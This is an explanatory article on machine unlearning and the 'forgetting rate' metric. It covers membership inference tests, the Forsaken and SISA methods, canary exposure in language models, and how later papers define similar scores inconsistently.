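# The forgetting rate: measuring whether a machine learning model has forgotten removed data

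## What does it mean for a trained model to forget data?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine learning model so that chosen training data no longer affects it, ideally with less computation than training the model again. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits the idea to the computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who published it in 2015. Many methods have followed, and each needs evidence that it works. In *Learn to Forget* (2020), Liu, Ma and colleagues proposed a score called the forgetting rate to provide this evidence. Among the removed samples that a statistical test recognised as training data before unlearning, it is the net share that the test no longer recognises afterwards.

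One reason to remove data is legal. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data. Agencia Tributaria's *Right of deletion*, a notice from Spain's tax agency that reprints the article, lists grounds for erasure, including that the organisation no longer needs the data or that the person has withdrawn consent. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that the right has exceptions, for instance where freedom of expression or a legal obligation requires the processing.

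Deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it, and the model can still reveal the record. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can establish that your record was in the training data has learned your diagnosis. Data may also be removed because it is wrong, or because someone planted it to corrupt the model, which researchers call poisoning. The reason for removal affects what counts as success. After poisoning, it may be enough that the model's accuracy recovers. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) focuses on privacy and sets a much stricter standard, that the removed data should contribute nothing to the model.

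### From a photo to a list of confidences

Most of the early work concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes in the pixels of a photo and computes one raw score for each class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_n}}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes, deer, horse and dog, and gives a photo of a deer the raw scores 4, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. This list is the confidence vector, and the model predicts the class with the largest number.

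Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps. Each step lowers a penalty, called the loss, on a small batch of training samples. The usual loss for a classifier is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the labelled class. If the photo is labelled "deer", the loss is about 0.07 and training has little left to correct. If the user who uploaded the photo labelled it "horse" by mistake, the loss is about 3.1, and training pushes the weights toward a model that predicts "horse" for this photo. A large network can usually learn a wrong label like this. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research showing that standard networks can memorise whole datasets of random labels.

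Training minimizes the loss only on the training samples, so models tend to be more confident on those samples than on new ones of the same kind. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as overfit if its expected loss on fresh data is much greater than its expected loss on the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) reports a very wide gap for a model trained with Google's cloud service to sort shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. The model was right on 99.9% of its training records and about 66% of other records.

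Overfitting is only part of the explanation. Shokri and colleagues found it harder to tell training records from other records with an Amazon model for the same task than with the Google model, even though the Amazon model had a wider gap, 100% against about 50%. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make membership detectable but isn't necessary. To show that it isn't necessary, they constructed a malicious training algorithm whose models hardly overfit but still reveal who was in the data.

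### Retraining and its substitutes

An unlearning request splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the samples to remove, and a retain set, which holds everything else. The surest way to carry out the request is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set. This retrained model is the usual standard of comparison because it was not trained on the forget set. Retraining is often far too expensive, however. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2023.

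For simple models, Cao and Yang did something close to subtracting a training example's contribution from the weights. They made the models depend on the data only through a few sums that are easy to update. This is harder in a neural network, because every training step starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced. Once the mislabelled deer photo has changed the weights, every later step depends on it a little, and nobody has an efficient way to work out how much.

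Training is also random. Batches come in a different order each time, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define unlearning by the probability distribution over the models a procedure could produce. Training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set must yield the same distribution as training without the forget set. Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one sample can affect a model, does not meet this standard, because the limit must be above zero for the model to learn anything.

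Exact unlearning meets the definition. The best-known method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. It divides the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each shard is split into slices that are added to training one at a time, and the system saves the weights before adding each slice. To remove a photo, the operator retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last weights saved before the photo was added. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 removal requests on shopping data, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, it was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by about 19 points, although starting from an already trained model avoided most of that loss. The operator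 also has to set up the shards and slices before training begins.

Approximate unlearning (Hayes and colleagues call it inexact) edits the finished model instead, for example with a few extra training steps that raise the loss on the forget set. It usually takes much less computation than retraining, but it usually comes without a guarantee. The goal is a model that resembles the retrained one and is still accurate on its task. Accuracy is easy to check, but Hayes and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed measure of resemblance. Comparing weights is unreliable because two networks can compute the same function with quite different weights. So researchers mostly compare outputs, often with a membership test, which guesses whether a given sample was in a model's training data.

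### Three meanings of "memorised"

Liu and colleagues include the membership test in their definition of unlearning. They call unlearning perfect if an ideal test classifies every forget-set sample as training data before the procedure and as not training data after it, while the model's outputs on the retain set stay exactly the same. This definition concerns what a model outputs, whereas the one from Bourtoule and colleagues concerns how the model could have been produced. Researchers use the word "memorised" with both kinds of definition, and it can mean at least three different things: a test identifies the sample as training data, the model can reproduce the sample, or the sample still influences the model.

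Liu and colleagues call data in-distribution if it comes from the distribution the model is supposed to learn, and out-of-distribution if it doesn't. They would class the deer labelled "horse" as out-of-distribution because its label is wrong, even though a deer is a suitable subject. A photo can also be out-of-distribution because its subject is foreign to the task. For example, the researchers took pictures of skirts, labelled them as birds and added them to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck. Liu and colleagues care most about out-of-distribution data because users may upload it by accident and it may well be private.

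Membership tests often recognise such photos as training data. When Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with mislabelled pictures mixed in, their test flagged 168 of the 200 that they meant to remove. This doesn't imply that the classifier could reproduce any of them, since it outputs only ten numbers. Shokri and colleagues show pictures that an earlier technique, model inversion, recovered from a CIFAR-10 classifier. These pictures match no training image, and the best of them looks vaguely like an average truck. A better technique might do better, but recovering a training example is harder than recognising one, and Carlini and colleagues treat it as a separate attack, called extraction. Extraction matters most for models that generate text or images, which can output a training example outright.

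The test did not flag the other 32 mislabelled photos, although the model had trained on them too. A sample can evidently be used in training without leaving a trace that this test can detect. Shokri and colleagues found a starker example with a model they trained on 10,000 census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. When their test classified a record as training data, it was right 50.3% of the time, no better than a coin toss, even though the model had learned only from those records.

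Unlearning can produce the same separation. For example, an edit might spread the classifier's confidence evenly over several animals when it is given the mislabelled deer photo. The test might then classify the photo as unseen, even though the original error still influences the weights enough that the model labels other deer as horses.

A test can also flag a photo that has no influence on the model. The figures from Liu and colleagues imply that the test still flagged about 11 of the 200 mislabelled photos after the model was fully retrained without them. They attribute this to the general ability of neural networks, since a retrained model can be highly confident about a photo it has never processed. The deer photo suggests one way this could happen. The original model classifies it as a horse with great confidence because of the bad label, and the retrained model is just as sure it is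 a deer because the photo plainly shows one. A test that measures confidence but ignores the class may flag the photo both times.

Influence is the hardest of the three to measure. Hayes and colleagues call both defining and tracing one person's influence on a large network's weights an open research problem. Recognition is much easier to measure, which is largely why a score like the forgetting rate uses it.

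### How a membership test works

Shokri and colleagues devised the membership test for machine learning models as an attack on privacy, and most papers still call it a membership inference attack. Liu and colleagues call it a "membership oracle". The tester doesn't have a list of the target model's training data, so they build a stand-in, called a shadow model, for which they do have one.

Liu and colleagues followed a simplified method from *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). The tester starts with a dataset similar to the one behind the target model, splits it into two halves, and trains the shadow model on one half, ideally with the same architecture and settings as the target. The tester then runs both halves through the shadow model and records a confidence vector for every sample. Salem and colleagues keep only the three largest numbers from each vector, in descending order,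 and label them 1 if the sample was in the shadow model's training half and 0 if it was not.

The tester then trains a second, much smaller classifier on this table of confidences and known answers. In the simplest case, the classifier learns that a pattern like 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 usually belongs to a training sample and one like 0.55, 0.25, 0.10 to an unseen one. Finally, the tester feeds the sample being tested, such as the deer, to the target model and passes the resulting confidences to the small classifier, which labels it "training data" or "not training data". The method assumes that similar models trained on similar data behave alike, so that a pattern learned from the shadow model also applies to the target.

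The original method from Shokri and colleagues used many shadow models, 100 for CIFAR-10, and a separate second classifier for each class. Salem and colleagues found that a single shadow model and a single second classifier did about as well. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that tests using only a model's outputs are nearly as effective as those that inspect its weights, since a sample's final loss is the strongest single predictor of membership.

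Any such test can miss training samples and wrongly flag unseen ones, so two rates describe how well it performs. The true-positive rate is the share of training samples that the test flags as training data, and the false-positive rate is the share of unseen samples that it flags. If a test flags 84 of 100 training samples and 20 of 100 unseen ones, its true-positive rate is 84% and its false-positive rate is 20%. Neither rate means much alone, since a test that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100%. Yeom and colleagues therefore subtract the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate and call the result the test's advantage, which is 64 percentage points in this example. A test that guesses at random has an advantage of zero.

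Both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate affect how well the test can check unlearning. If the true-positive rate is low, the test misses many forget-set samples even before unlearning, so it cannot detect their removal. The false-positive rate matters because a retrained model has never seen the forget set, yet the test should still flag some of it, about as often as it flags other unseen samples of the same kind. The 11 mislabelled photos still flagged after retraining, 5.5% of the 200, are such false positives. An unlearning method that reduced this number to zero would have gone further than retraining does.

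## What did Liu and colleagues find when they used the forgetting rate?

Liu and colleagues introduced the forgetting rate (FR) together with an unlearning method of their own, Forsaken, and used the score to compare Forsaken with earlier methods. To compute it, they run the same membership test on the forget set before and after unlearning. If the test flags $BT$ samples as training data beforehand, and the number it classifies as unseen rises from $BF$ to $AF$, then

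$$FR = \frac{AF - BF}{BT} \times 100\%$$

Liu and colleagues used Forsaken to make the CIFAR-10 classifier forget 200 mislabelled photos. The test first classified 168 of them as training data and 32 as unseen. After Forsaken, it classified 187 as unseen, so the forgetting rate is (187 − 32)/168, or 92.26%.

The figures differ between the paper's earlier and revised versions. In the revised version, Forsaken scores 97.62% on the same task.

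### How Forsaken works

Forsaken slightly changes a trained model's weights so that the model's outputs on the forget set resemble its outputs on data it never trained on.

To find out what those outputs look like, the operator first collects data that is irrelevant to the task and was not in the training set. For a model that recognises the digits 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues suggest pictures of letters. The operator runs this data through the model, groups it by predicted class, and averages the confidence vectors in each group. Each forget-set sample then gets the average for its label as a target. If the sample is a deer photo that a user labelled "horse", its target is the average output for the irrelevant pictures that the model classifies as horses.

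Liu and colleagues rejected a simpler target, equal confidence in every class. Neural networks favor some class even on random noise, so perfectly even outputs would make the removed samples easy to identify. Forcing the model to produce such outputs also tends to damage what it has learned from the retain set.

An optimiser then searches for the change, $\mu$. At each step $t$ it proposes a version $\mu_t$ and subtracts it from the original weights $\theta_0$, scaled by a constant $\xi$:

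$$\theta_t = \theta_0 - \xi\,\mu_t$$

It runs the forget set through the altered model, compares the outputs $\Upsilon$ with the targets $\mathcal{P}$, and adjusts $\mu$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL}(\Upsilon, \mathcal{P}) + \lambda \lVert \mu_t \rVert_1$$

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a confidence vector $y$ and a target $q$, it is $\sum_i y_i \log(y_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the model gives the deer photo 0.96 for horse, 0.02 for deer and 0.02 for dog, and the target is 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The divergence is about 0.36. If a change to the weights brings the output to 0.66, 0.18 and 0.16, the divergence falls to about 0.01. The model still classifies the photo as a horse, but with less confidence.

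The second term is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of all the changes to the weights. It protects what the model learned from other data, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A large $\lambda$ keeps the weights close to the originals but may leave the forget set recognisable, while a small one means the outputs can move closer to their targets, at a greater risk to accuracy. Liu and colleagues also tried penalties that weigh large changes more heavily, but these sometimes stopped the search from making progress.

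The search took between 20 and 60 steps in the main experiments. The operator then applies the final $\mu$ to the model as a single update. This makes Forsaken usable in federated learning, where people train the model on their own devices and send the operator only weight updates. A user could compute $\mu$ from their own data and send it in place of an ordinary update.

Forsaken never works out how the forget set affected the weights during training. It adjusts the model's outputs on that set until they look like outputs on unseen data, and the forgetting rate measures whether a test classifies them that way. The method therefore optimizes for almost exactly what the score measures. In the revised version, the researchers acknowledge that Forsaken has no provable guarantee.

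### Removing 200 samples

The experiments used eight standard datasets. Five supplied the main training data: CIFAR-10 and its 100-class relative CIFAR-100, film reviews from IMDB, news stories from Reuters, and News, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. The other three supplied only out-of-distribution samples, which Liu and colleagues mixed into the training data and later removed. They simulated such data in three ways:

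- They took pictures that suit the task and gave them wrong labels, for example by labelling birds from STL-10, another image collection, as trucks.
- They took samples from a different task. They added pictures of skirts and swimsuits from a collection called TinyImage to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and customer reviews to the IMDB data.
- They held back some of a dataset's own topics, such as 5 of the 20 in News, and inserted texts on those topics under the labels of the others.

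The default forget set had 200 samples. The researchers set aside another 1,000 out-of-distribution samples to compute Forsaken's targets. For each dataset, they trained one shadow model and built the membership test with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. These tests were 75.5% to 95.9% accurate, according to the revised version, so the weakest misclassified about one sample in four. The results are averages over ten trials.

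The image classifiers were heavily overfit, which favours a membership test. Those trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified at least 96% of their training images but at most 78% of test images. For CIFAR-100, the figures were almost 100% and about 50%. When Liu and colleagues applied Forsaken at different stages of training, it did slightly worse on less overtrained models.

The earlier version compares Forsaken with SISA and the summation-based unlearning of Cao and Yang. The revised version adds full retraining and a variant of SISA called SISA-DP. The table gives the earlier version's results. Its last two columns show the drop, in percentage points, in the share of the retain set that the test recognised.

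| Training data and source of removed samples | Flagged before, of 200 | FR, Forsaken | FR, summation | FR, SISA | Retain-set fall, Forsaken | Retain-set fall, SISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 168 | 92.26% | 88.69% | 92.26% | 26.64 | 23.91 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImage | 176 | 97.72% | 95.46% | 96.5% | 18.71 | 21.52 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImage | 117 | 82.91% | 92.31% | 85.47% | 20.45 | 41.31 |
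| IMDB, customer reviews | 195 | 97.43% | 50.77% | 96.41% | 2.62 | 2.19 |
| Reuters, held-back topics | 192 | 99.47% | 81.25% | 94.79% | 12.86 | 17.27 |
| News, held-back topics | 162 | 84.31% | 88.89% | 98.15% | 28.34 | 26.3 |

Forsaken averages about 92% across the six rows and SISA about 94%. Forsaken is ahead in three rows, behind in two and level in one.

Some of these gaps are only a few samples. Forsaken beats SISA by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 with TinyImage pictures because the test no longer flags 172 pictures instead of 170. In the revised version, Forsaken scores 97.62% on CIFAR-10 with STL-10 images, higher than the 93.45% for full retraining, the procedure it is supposed to approximate. That is a difference of seven photos, 164 against 157 of the 168 flagged at the start. The earlier tables don't show how much results varied between trials, so it is hard to know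 which differences would hold up if the trials were repeated. The gap on News is larger, with 136 samples for Forsaken and 159 for SISA.

One entry is also inconsistent. The counts for summation-based unlearning on IMDB imply a score of 46.67%, whereas the paper reports 50.77%.

### What happened to the data that should stay

On CIFAR-100, summation-based unlearning had the highest forgetting rate, 92.31%, but it made nearly all the training data unrecognisable to the membership test, including the data it was supposed to leave alone. The test recognised 82.56% of the retain set before unlearning and about 10% afterwards.

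The cause is that summation-based unlearning suits simple models, not neural networks. Liu and colleagues recorded the forget set's gradients (the directions in which those samples had pushed the weights) in every pass through the data, then subtracted them all in one extra pass. Later training steps had depended on those changes to the weights, so subtracting them afterwards left the later updates pointing in slightly the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues report a dramatic loss of training accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bourtoule and colleagues had already warned that the method diverges without limit on neural networks unless training takes only a few steps. The method was therefore a weak competitor for Forsaken from the start.

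The forgetting rate ignores the retain set, so Liu and colleagues added a second score to detect this kind of damage. In the earlier version, this score is the fall in percentage points shown in the table. The revised version uses the catastrophic forgetting rate (CFR), which divides that fall by the share recognised at the start, as the forgetting rate does for the forget set. A good method has a high forgetting rate and a low CFR.

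Forsaken does far better than summation on this measure, but it still affects the retain set. On CIFAR-10 with STL-10 images, the test recognised 99.65% of the retain set before unlearning and 73% after it. CIFAR-10 has tens of thousands of training images, so making 155 photos unrecognisable to the test did the same to thousands that nobody asked to remove. The model may still classify those images correctly, but with less confidence, and the researchers report an accuracy loss of under 5% for Forsaken. However, two tables in the revised version give the same accuracy losses for different datasets, so it is unclear which loss belongs to which dataset.

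In the earlier version, Forsaken has the smallest fall in three rows and SISA has the smallest in the other three. The revised text describes Forsaken's CFR as the lowest throughout, but in its table SISA's is lower on IMDB, at 2.19% compared with 2.92% for Forsaken.

### Was SISA a fair opponent?

Unlike Forsaken, SISA guarantees exact removal. However, *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the guarantee covers only removal requests that do not depend on the models the operator has already released. If people look at a model's behaviour before deciding what to withdraw, SISA needs modification.

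Liu and colleagues used SISA with 10 shards of 100 slices each, and asked it to remove 200 samples at once. This is well outside the range for which SISA was designed. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that if $K$ requests arrive together and fall at random on $S$ shards, the expected number of samples to retrain on is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right) - K$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set. The term $(1 - 1/S)^K$ is the chance that a given shard contains none of the removed samples. With 10 shards and 200 requests it is less than one in a billion, so the operator has to retrain every shard. Slices hardly help either. Each shard loses about 20 samples, and the earliest of them lies on average in the fifth or sixth of the 100 slices, so almost all the training has to run again. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only when there are fewer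 than about three requests per shard, which here would mean 30.

Forsaken took between 0.84 and 12.34 seconds to remove 200 samples, summation between 2.35 and 47.05, and SISA between 2.86 and 181.2. Forsaken was roughly 3 to 15 times as fast as SISA, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SISA had degraded to retraining the whole model. The revised version of the paper reports that Forsaken is 68 to 158 times as fast as full retraining. Forsaken takes longer when there are more samples to remove. On CIFAR-10 with TinyImage pictures, it took 3.12 seconds for 50 samples and 22.69 for 300. That is more than seven times as long for six times as many samples, though the researchers call the increase slight.

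SISA's forgetting rates are hard to interpret for another reason. The researchers built the membership test from an ordinary shadow model, then applied it to SISA's ensemble of ten networks, each trained on a tenth of the data. They did this deliberately to show the drawbacks of splitting up the data, and they note that the ensemble is less confident about its training data than a single network. The paper gives only one count of samples flagged before unlearning for all three methods, which suggests that SISA's scores compare an ordinary network before removal with an ensemble after it. If so, part of the change comes from switching to a different kind of model and would have appeared even if no data had been removed.

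### Planted sequences in a language model

All these experiments measure recognition. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Forsaken makes it harder to extract private text from a model. They used a language model, which predicts the next word or character in a text and can therefore reproduce its training data.

They used a measure called exposure, which Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, devised to quantify how strongly such a model has memorised a secret. The tester plants a made-up secret, called a canary, in the training data, for example "The random number is 281265017". After training, they rank all the numbers that could have stood in that place by how likely the model considers each one. For a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible secrets,

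$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

A canary that ranks first among the billion possible nine-digit numbers has an exposure of about 30, and the canary in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues did rank first. A canary in thousandth place would have an exposure of about 20. Each additional point halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model would need. A number that nobody planted has a median exposure of 1.

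Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so testers usually score a sample of them, fit a curve to the results and use the curve to estimate the exposure. These estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum. Carlini and colleagues compared them with attempts to extract canaries from models with about $2^{30}$ possible secrets. Extraction always worked when the estimate was above 33 and never worked when it was below 31.

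Liu and colleagues added 50 canaries (100 in the paper's revised version) to the Penn Treebank, a collection of financial news, and trained a small language model on it. The model was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text one item at a time. They then ran Forsaken with the canaries as the forget set. As it ran, the forgetting rate rose and the average exposure fell to a low level. Exposure measures how close the model comes to revealing a canary, so this result is the paper's best evidence that Forsaken does more than fool a membership test.

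These curves don't establish a safety threshold, such as an FR of 80% being enough protection. The argument for one depends on a claim by Liu and colleagues that the chance of extracting a sequence is negligible when its exposure is below 10. They cite *The Secret Sharer* for this, but that paper contains no such general rule. Its closest result concerns Smart Compose, Google's system for suggesting how to finish sentences in emails. A canary that Carlini and colleagues had inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which made it about 1,000 times as likely as a random phrase but still far from extractable.

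Whether an exposure of 10 is safe depends on how many secrets are possible. If the secret is one of a billion numbers, an attacker still needs about a million guesses. For a four-digit PIN, the maximum exposure is only about 13.3, and an exposure of 10 means that the right PIN is among the model's top ten. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses exposure to detect traces of secrets that a model never writes out, also notes that exposure values depend on the set of candidates. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies the measure beyond text, to models that predict people's movements.

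Averaging can also hide canaries that were not forgotten. Suppose the test flags all 50 canaries before unlearning and 10 afterwards, giving an FR of 80%. If the 40 forgotten canaries have an exposure of 3 and the other 10 still have an exposure of 30, the average is 8.4. That is below the supposed threshold, yet despite the 80% FR an attacker could probably extract those ten secrets, or come very close.

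It is also unclear what the forgetting rate means in this experiment. The score requires a membership test, and Liu and colleagues state that existing tests work only for classification. Someone could build a test from the list of confidences a language model produces for each next word or character. But a sentence yields many such lists, while a photo yields one, so the tester has to decide how to combine them. The paper does not explain how the researchers did this or whether they used another test, so readers cannot tell what the model had stopped doing when the score reached 80%.

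## What else do later papers call a forgetting rate?

Some later papers use "forgetting rate" to mean a fall in classification accuracy, which involves no membership test. Others count membership results much as Liu and colleagues do, but they count only after unlearning and call the measure something else. The same edit to the same model can have a forgetting rate of 89% by one definition and 18% by another.

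### Accuracy on the removed data

Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation*, unlearn data by adding a little noise to selected weights and then training briefly on the retain set. They evaluate the result with what they call a novel metric, the forgetting rate:

$$FR = \frac{Acc_{before} - Acc_{after}}{Acc_{before}}$$

Here $Acc_{before}$ is the original model's accuracy on the forget set, and $Acc_{after}$ is the unlearned model's accuracy on the same samples. They define it without reference to Liu and colleagues, who used the name four years earlier.

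Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *How Secure Is Forgetting?*, a survey of attacks on machine learning and their links to unlearning, give an equivalent formula:

$$FR = 1 - \frac{A_{after}}{A_{before}}$$

They credit *Learn to Forget*, but the score in that paper counts membership results instead. The survey also lists a metric called accuracy drop, $|A_{before} - A_{after}|/A_{before}$. It describes this metric as measuring harm to the remaining data, but defines both accuracies on the removed data. As printed, accuracy drop is identical to the survey's forgetting rate whenever accuracy falls.

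Accuracy is easy to measure and is a sensible choice for some removals. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes accuracy-based metrics as the most widely used, and treats membership tests as irrelevant when the aim is to forget a whole class. A model retrained without any horses never learns to answer "horse", so its accuracy on horses should fall to about zero.

The score can also work for the deer photo labelled "horse" if accuracy means agreement with the wrong label. The retrained model will probably classify the photo as a deer, which counts as forgetting. If accuracy meant agreement with the correct label, it would rise on such photos, and the forgetting rate would be negative.

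Accuracy is a poor measure of forgetting when the removed samples are correctly labelled and chosen at random, because a good model also correctly classifies most images it has never seen. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia and colleagues (2023) retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier without a random tenth of its training images. The retrained model correctly classified 94.59% of the removed images, almost the same as its 94.42% on test images. If the original model had classified all the removed images correctly, full retraining would have an accuracy-based forgetting rate of only about 5%.

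Zuo and colleagues recognise this problem. To get a clearer signal, they train a second network to add slight noise to the removed images, so that the original model still classifies them correctly but the unlearned model does not. They define the unlearning degree as the difference between the two models' accuracies on the altered images. However, this training rewards any difference between the models, even one unrelated to the removed data. Some of the difference could come from the noise that their method adds to the weights.

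### Membership counts taken only after unlearning

Jia and colleagues studied whether unlearning is easier in a network that has had most of its weights removed. One of their metrics is MIA-efficacy, where MIA stands for membership inference attack:

$$\text{MIA-Efficacy} = \frac{TN}{|\mathcal{D}_f|}$$

$TN$ is the number of forget-set samples that the test classifies as unseen after unlearning, and $|\mathcal{D}_f|$ is the size of the forget set. The researchers know which samples the model trained on, so they don't need a shadow model. They build the test from equal numbers of retain-set and test-set samples.

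In the notation of Liu and colleagues, $TN$ is $AF$, and $|\mathcal{D}_f|$ is $BT + BF$. Let $b = BF/(BT + BF)$ be the share of the forget set that the test already classified as unseen before unlearning. Dividing the top and bottom of the original forgetting rate by the size of the forget set gives

$$FR = \frac{\text{MIA-Efficacy} - b}{1 - b}$$

The two scores are equal if the test flagged every sample at the start or none at the end. Otherwise MIA-efficacy is higher, because it also counts samples that the test didn't flag at the start.

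Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, report the opposite share. Their paper introduces DELETE, a method for removing whole classes, and its MIA score is the proportion of the forget set that the test still flags, so lower is better. If $r_{before}$ and $r_{after}$ are the flagged shares before and after unlearning, then

$$FR = 1 - \frac{r_{after}}{r_{before}}$$

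This has the same form as the survey's formula, but it uses the share flagged instead of accuracy. That similarity may be why the two scores have the same name.

A score is harder to interpret when it leaves out the count before unlearning. Suppose a test flags 10 of 100 removed photos after unlearning. MIA-efficacy is then 90%, whether the test flagged 90 of the photos beforehand or only those same 10. The forgetting rate is 88.9% in the first case and zero in the second.

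Experiments by Liu and colleagues show that the difference can be large. When they added TinyImage pictures to CIFAR-100, their test missed 83 of the 200 before any unlearning, so the MIA-efficacy would already have been 41.5%. In the revised version of the paper, summation-based unlearning has a forgetting rate of 71.79% on this task, which corresponds to an MIA-efficacy of 83.5%.

This makes one result from Jia and colleagues hard to interpret. They trained a model on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and tried to remove a whole digit by training further on the others. The model still classified 88.5% of the removed images correctly, yet MIA-efficacy was 86.1%. Their table has no row for the original model, so readers can't tell how many of those images the test had missed from the start. Zhou and colleagues include that row, so readers can estimate the forgetting rate.

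The missing count doesn't change how methods rank when researchers compare them on the same model, forget set and test, because $b$ is then the same for every method. It does matter in comparisons across datasets or papers. The share still flagged more directly shows how many of the removed people an attacker could recognise today.

Papers disagree similarly about the retain set. Jia and colleagues also measure how much of it the test recognises, call this MIA-privacy, and treat a low value as good because it means less leakage. Liu and colleagues count a fall in the same quantity as catastrophic forgetting. Zuo and colleagues again use accuracy, defining the memory retention rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on the retain set divided by the original model's accuracy on the forget set. This rate can exceed 100% if the forget set was unusually hard.

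### One example, six scores

Suppose an operator removes 100 images from a classifier. A membership test flags 90 of them before unlearning and 10 afterwards, and the classifier's accuracy on them falls from 98% to 80%. The table includes unlearning accuracy, which Jia and colleagues define as one minus accuracy on the forget set.

| Score | Calculation | With no unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
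| Forgetting rate, from membership results | (90 − 10)/90 | 0% | 88.9% |
| Forgetting rate, from accuracy | (98 − 80)/98 | 0% | 18.4% |
| MIA-efficacy | 90/100 | 10% | 90% |
| Share still flagged | 10/100 | 90% | 10% |
| Unlearning accuracy | 1 − 0.80 | 2% | 20% |
| Accuracy on the forget set | 80/100 | 98% | 80% |

The two forgetting rates differ because the model's confidence can fall enough to change the test's result without changing the model's answer. In this example, the model classifies 80 of the 100 images correctly and the test classifies 90 as unseen, so at least 70 images are in both groups.

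The values in the first and third rows are close only because the test flagged most of the images before unlearning. If it had flagged 50 before unlearning and 10 after, MIA-efficacy would still be 90%, but the forgetting rate would fall to 80%.

### When accuracy and membership disagree

*Challenging Forgets* (2024) reports a case where membership test results changed but accuracy hardly did. The study looked for the forget sets that are hardest to unlearn and tried several methods on them. One was random labelling, which trains the model on wrong labels for the removed samples. Afterwards, the model still classified about 98% of the forget set correctly, but the membership test classified about 97% of it as unseen.

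Even after full retraining without these samples, the test classified almost none of them as unseen, so it would almost certainly have classified them as seen in the original model too. The forgetting rate here would be about 2% if based on accuracy and close to 97% if based on membership results. The higher rate does not indicate success, because it puts the model much further from the retrained one.

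The reverse can happen if an edit changes the model's answer but not its confidence, since a membership test like the one from Salem and colleagues ignores which class the model predicts. If a model goes from 99% sure that each removed photo shows a deer to 99% sure that each shows a horse, the forgetting rate based on accuracy is 100%, and the rate based on membership results is zero.

Zhou and colleagues report a milder case with Boundary Shrink, an earlier method that retrains the model to put the removed images in other classes. They used it to remove one CIFAR-10 class from Swin-T, an image network. Accuracy on the removed images fell from 85% to 5.54%, while the share flagged by the membership test fell from 82.94% to 11.36%. The forgetting rate is therefore 93.5% from accuracy and, if the test applied the same rule both times, about 86.3% from membership results. At least 5.8% of the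 removed images were misclassified by the model but still flagged by the test.

### Reading a reported score

Recent papers often report these quantities, but their names for them are no more consistent. *TraceHiding* (Faraji and Papagelis, 2025), which presents a method for models trained on people's movements, defines unlearning accuracy as Jia and colleagues do and treats a higher value as better forgetting. *OFMU* (2025), *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) use the same name for accuracy itself, so a lower value means better forgetting.

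Membership scores vary in the same way. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses MIA-efficacy, where higher is better, while *Siamese Machine Unlearning with Knowledge Vaporization and Concentration* (2024) uses the MIA rate on the forget set, where lower is better. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* sets a target of 50% accuracy for the membership test, the same as guessing.

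The abbreviation FR is also ambiguous. In *SALAD* (2025), a study of language models that help design computer chips, it stands for "Forget ROUGE", which measures how much of a removed answer's wording appears in the model's own answer. A score of 90% is good on Liu and colleagues' scale, but here it means the model still reproduces most of the text.

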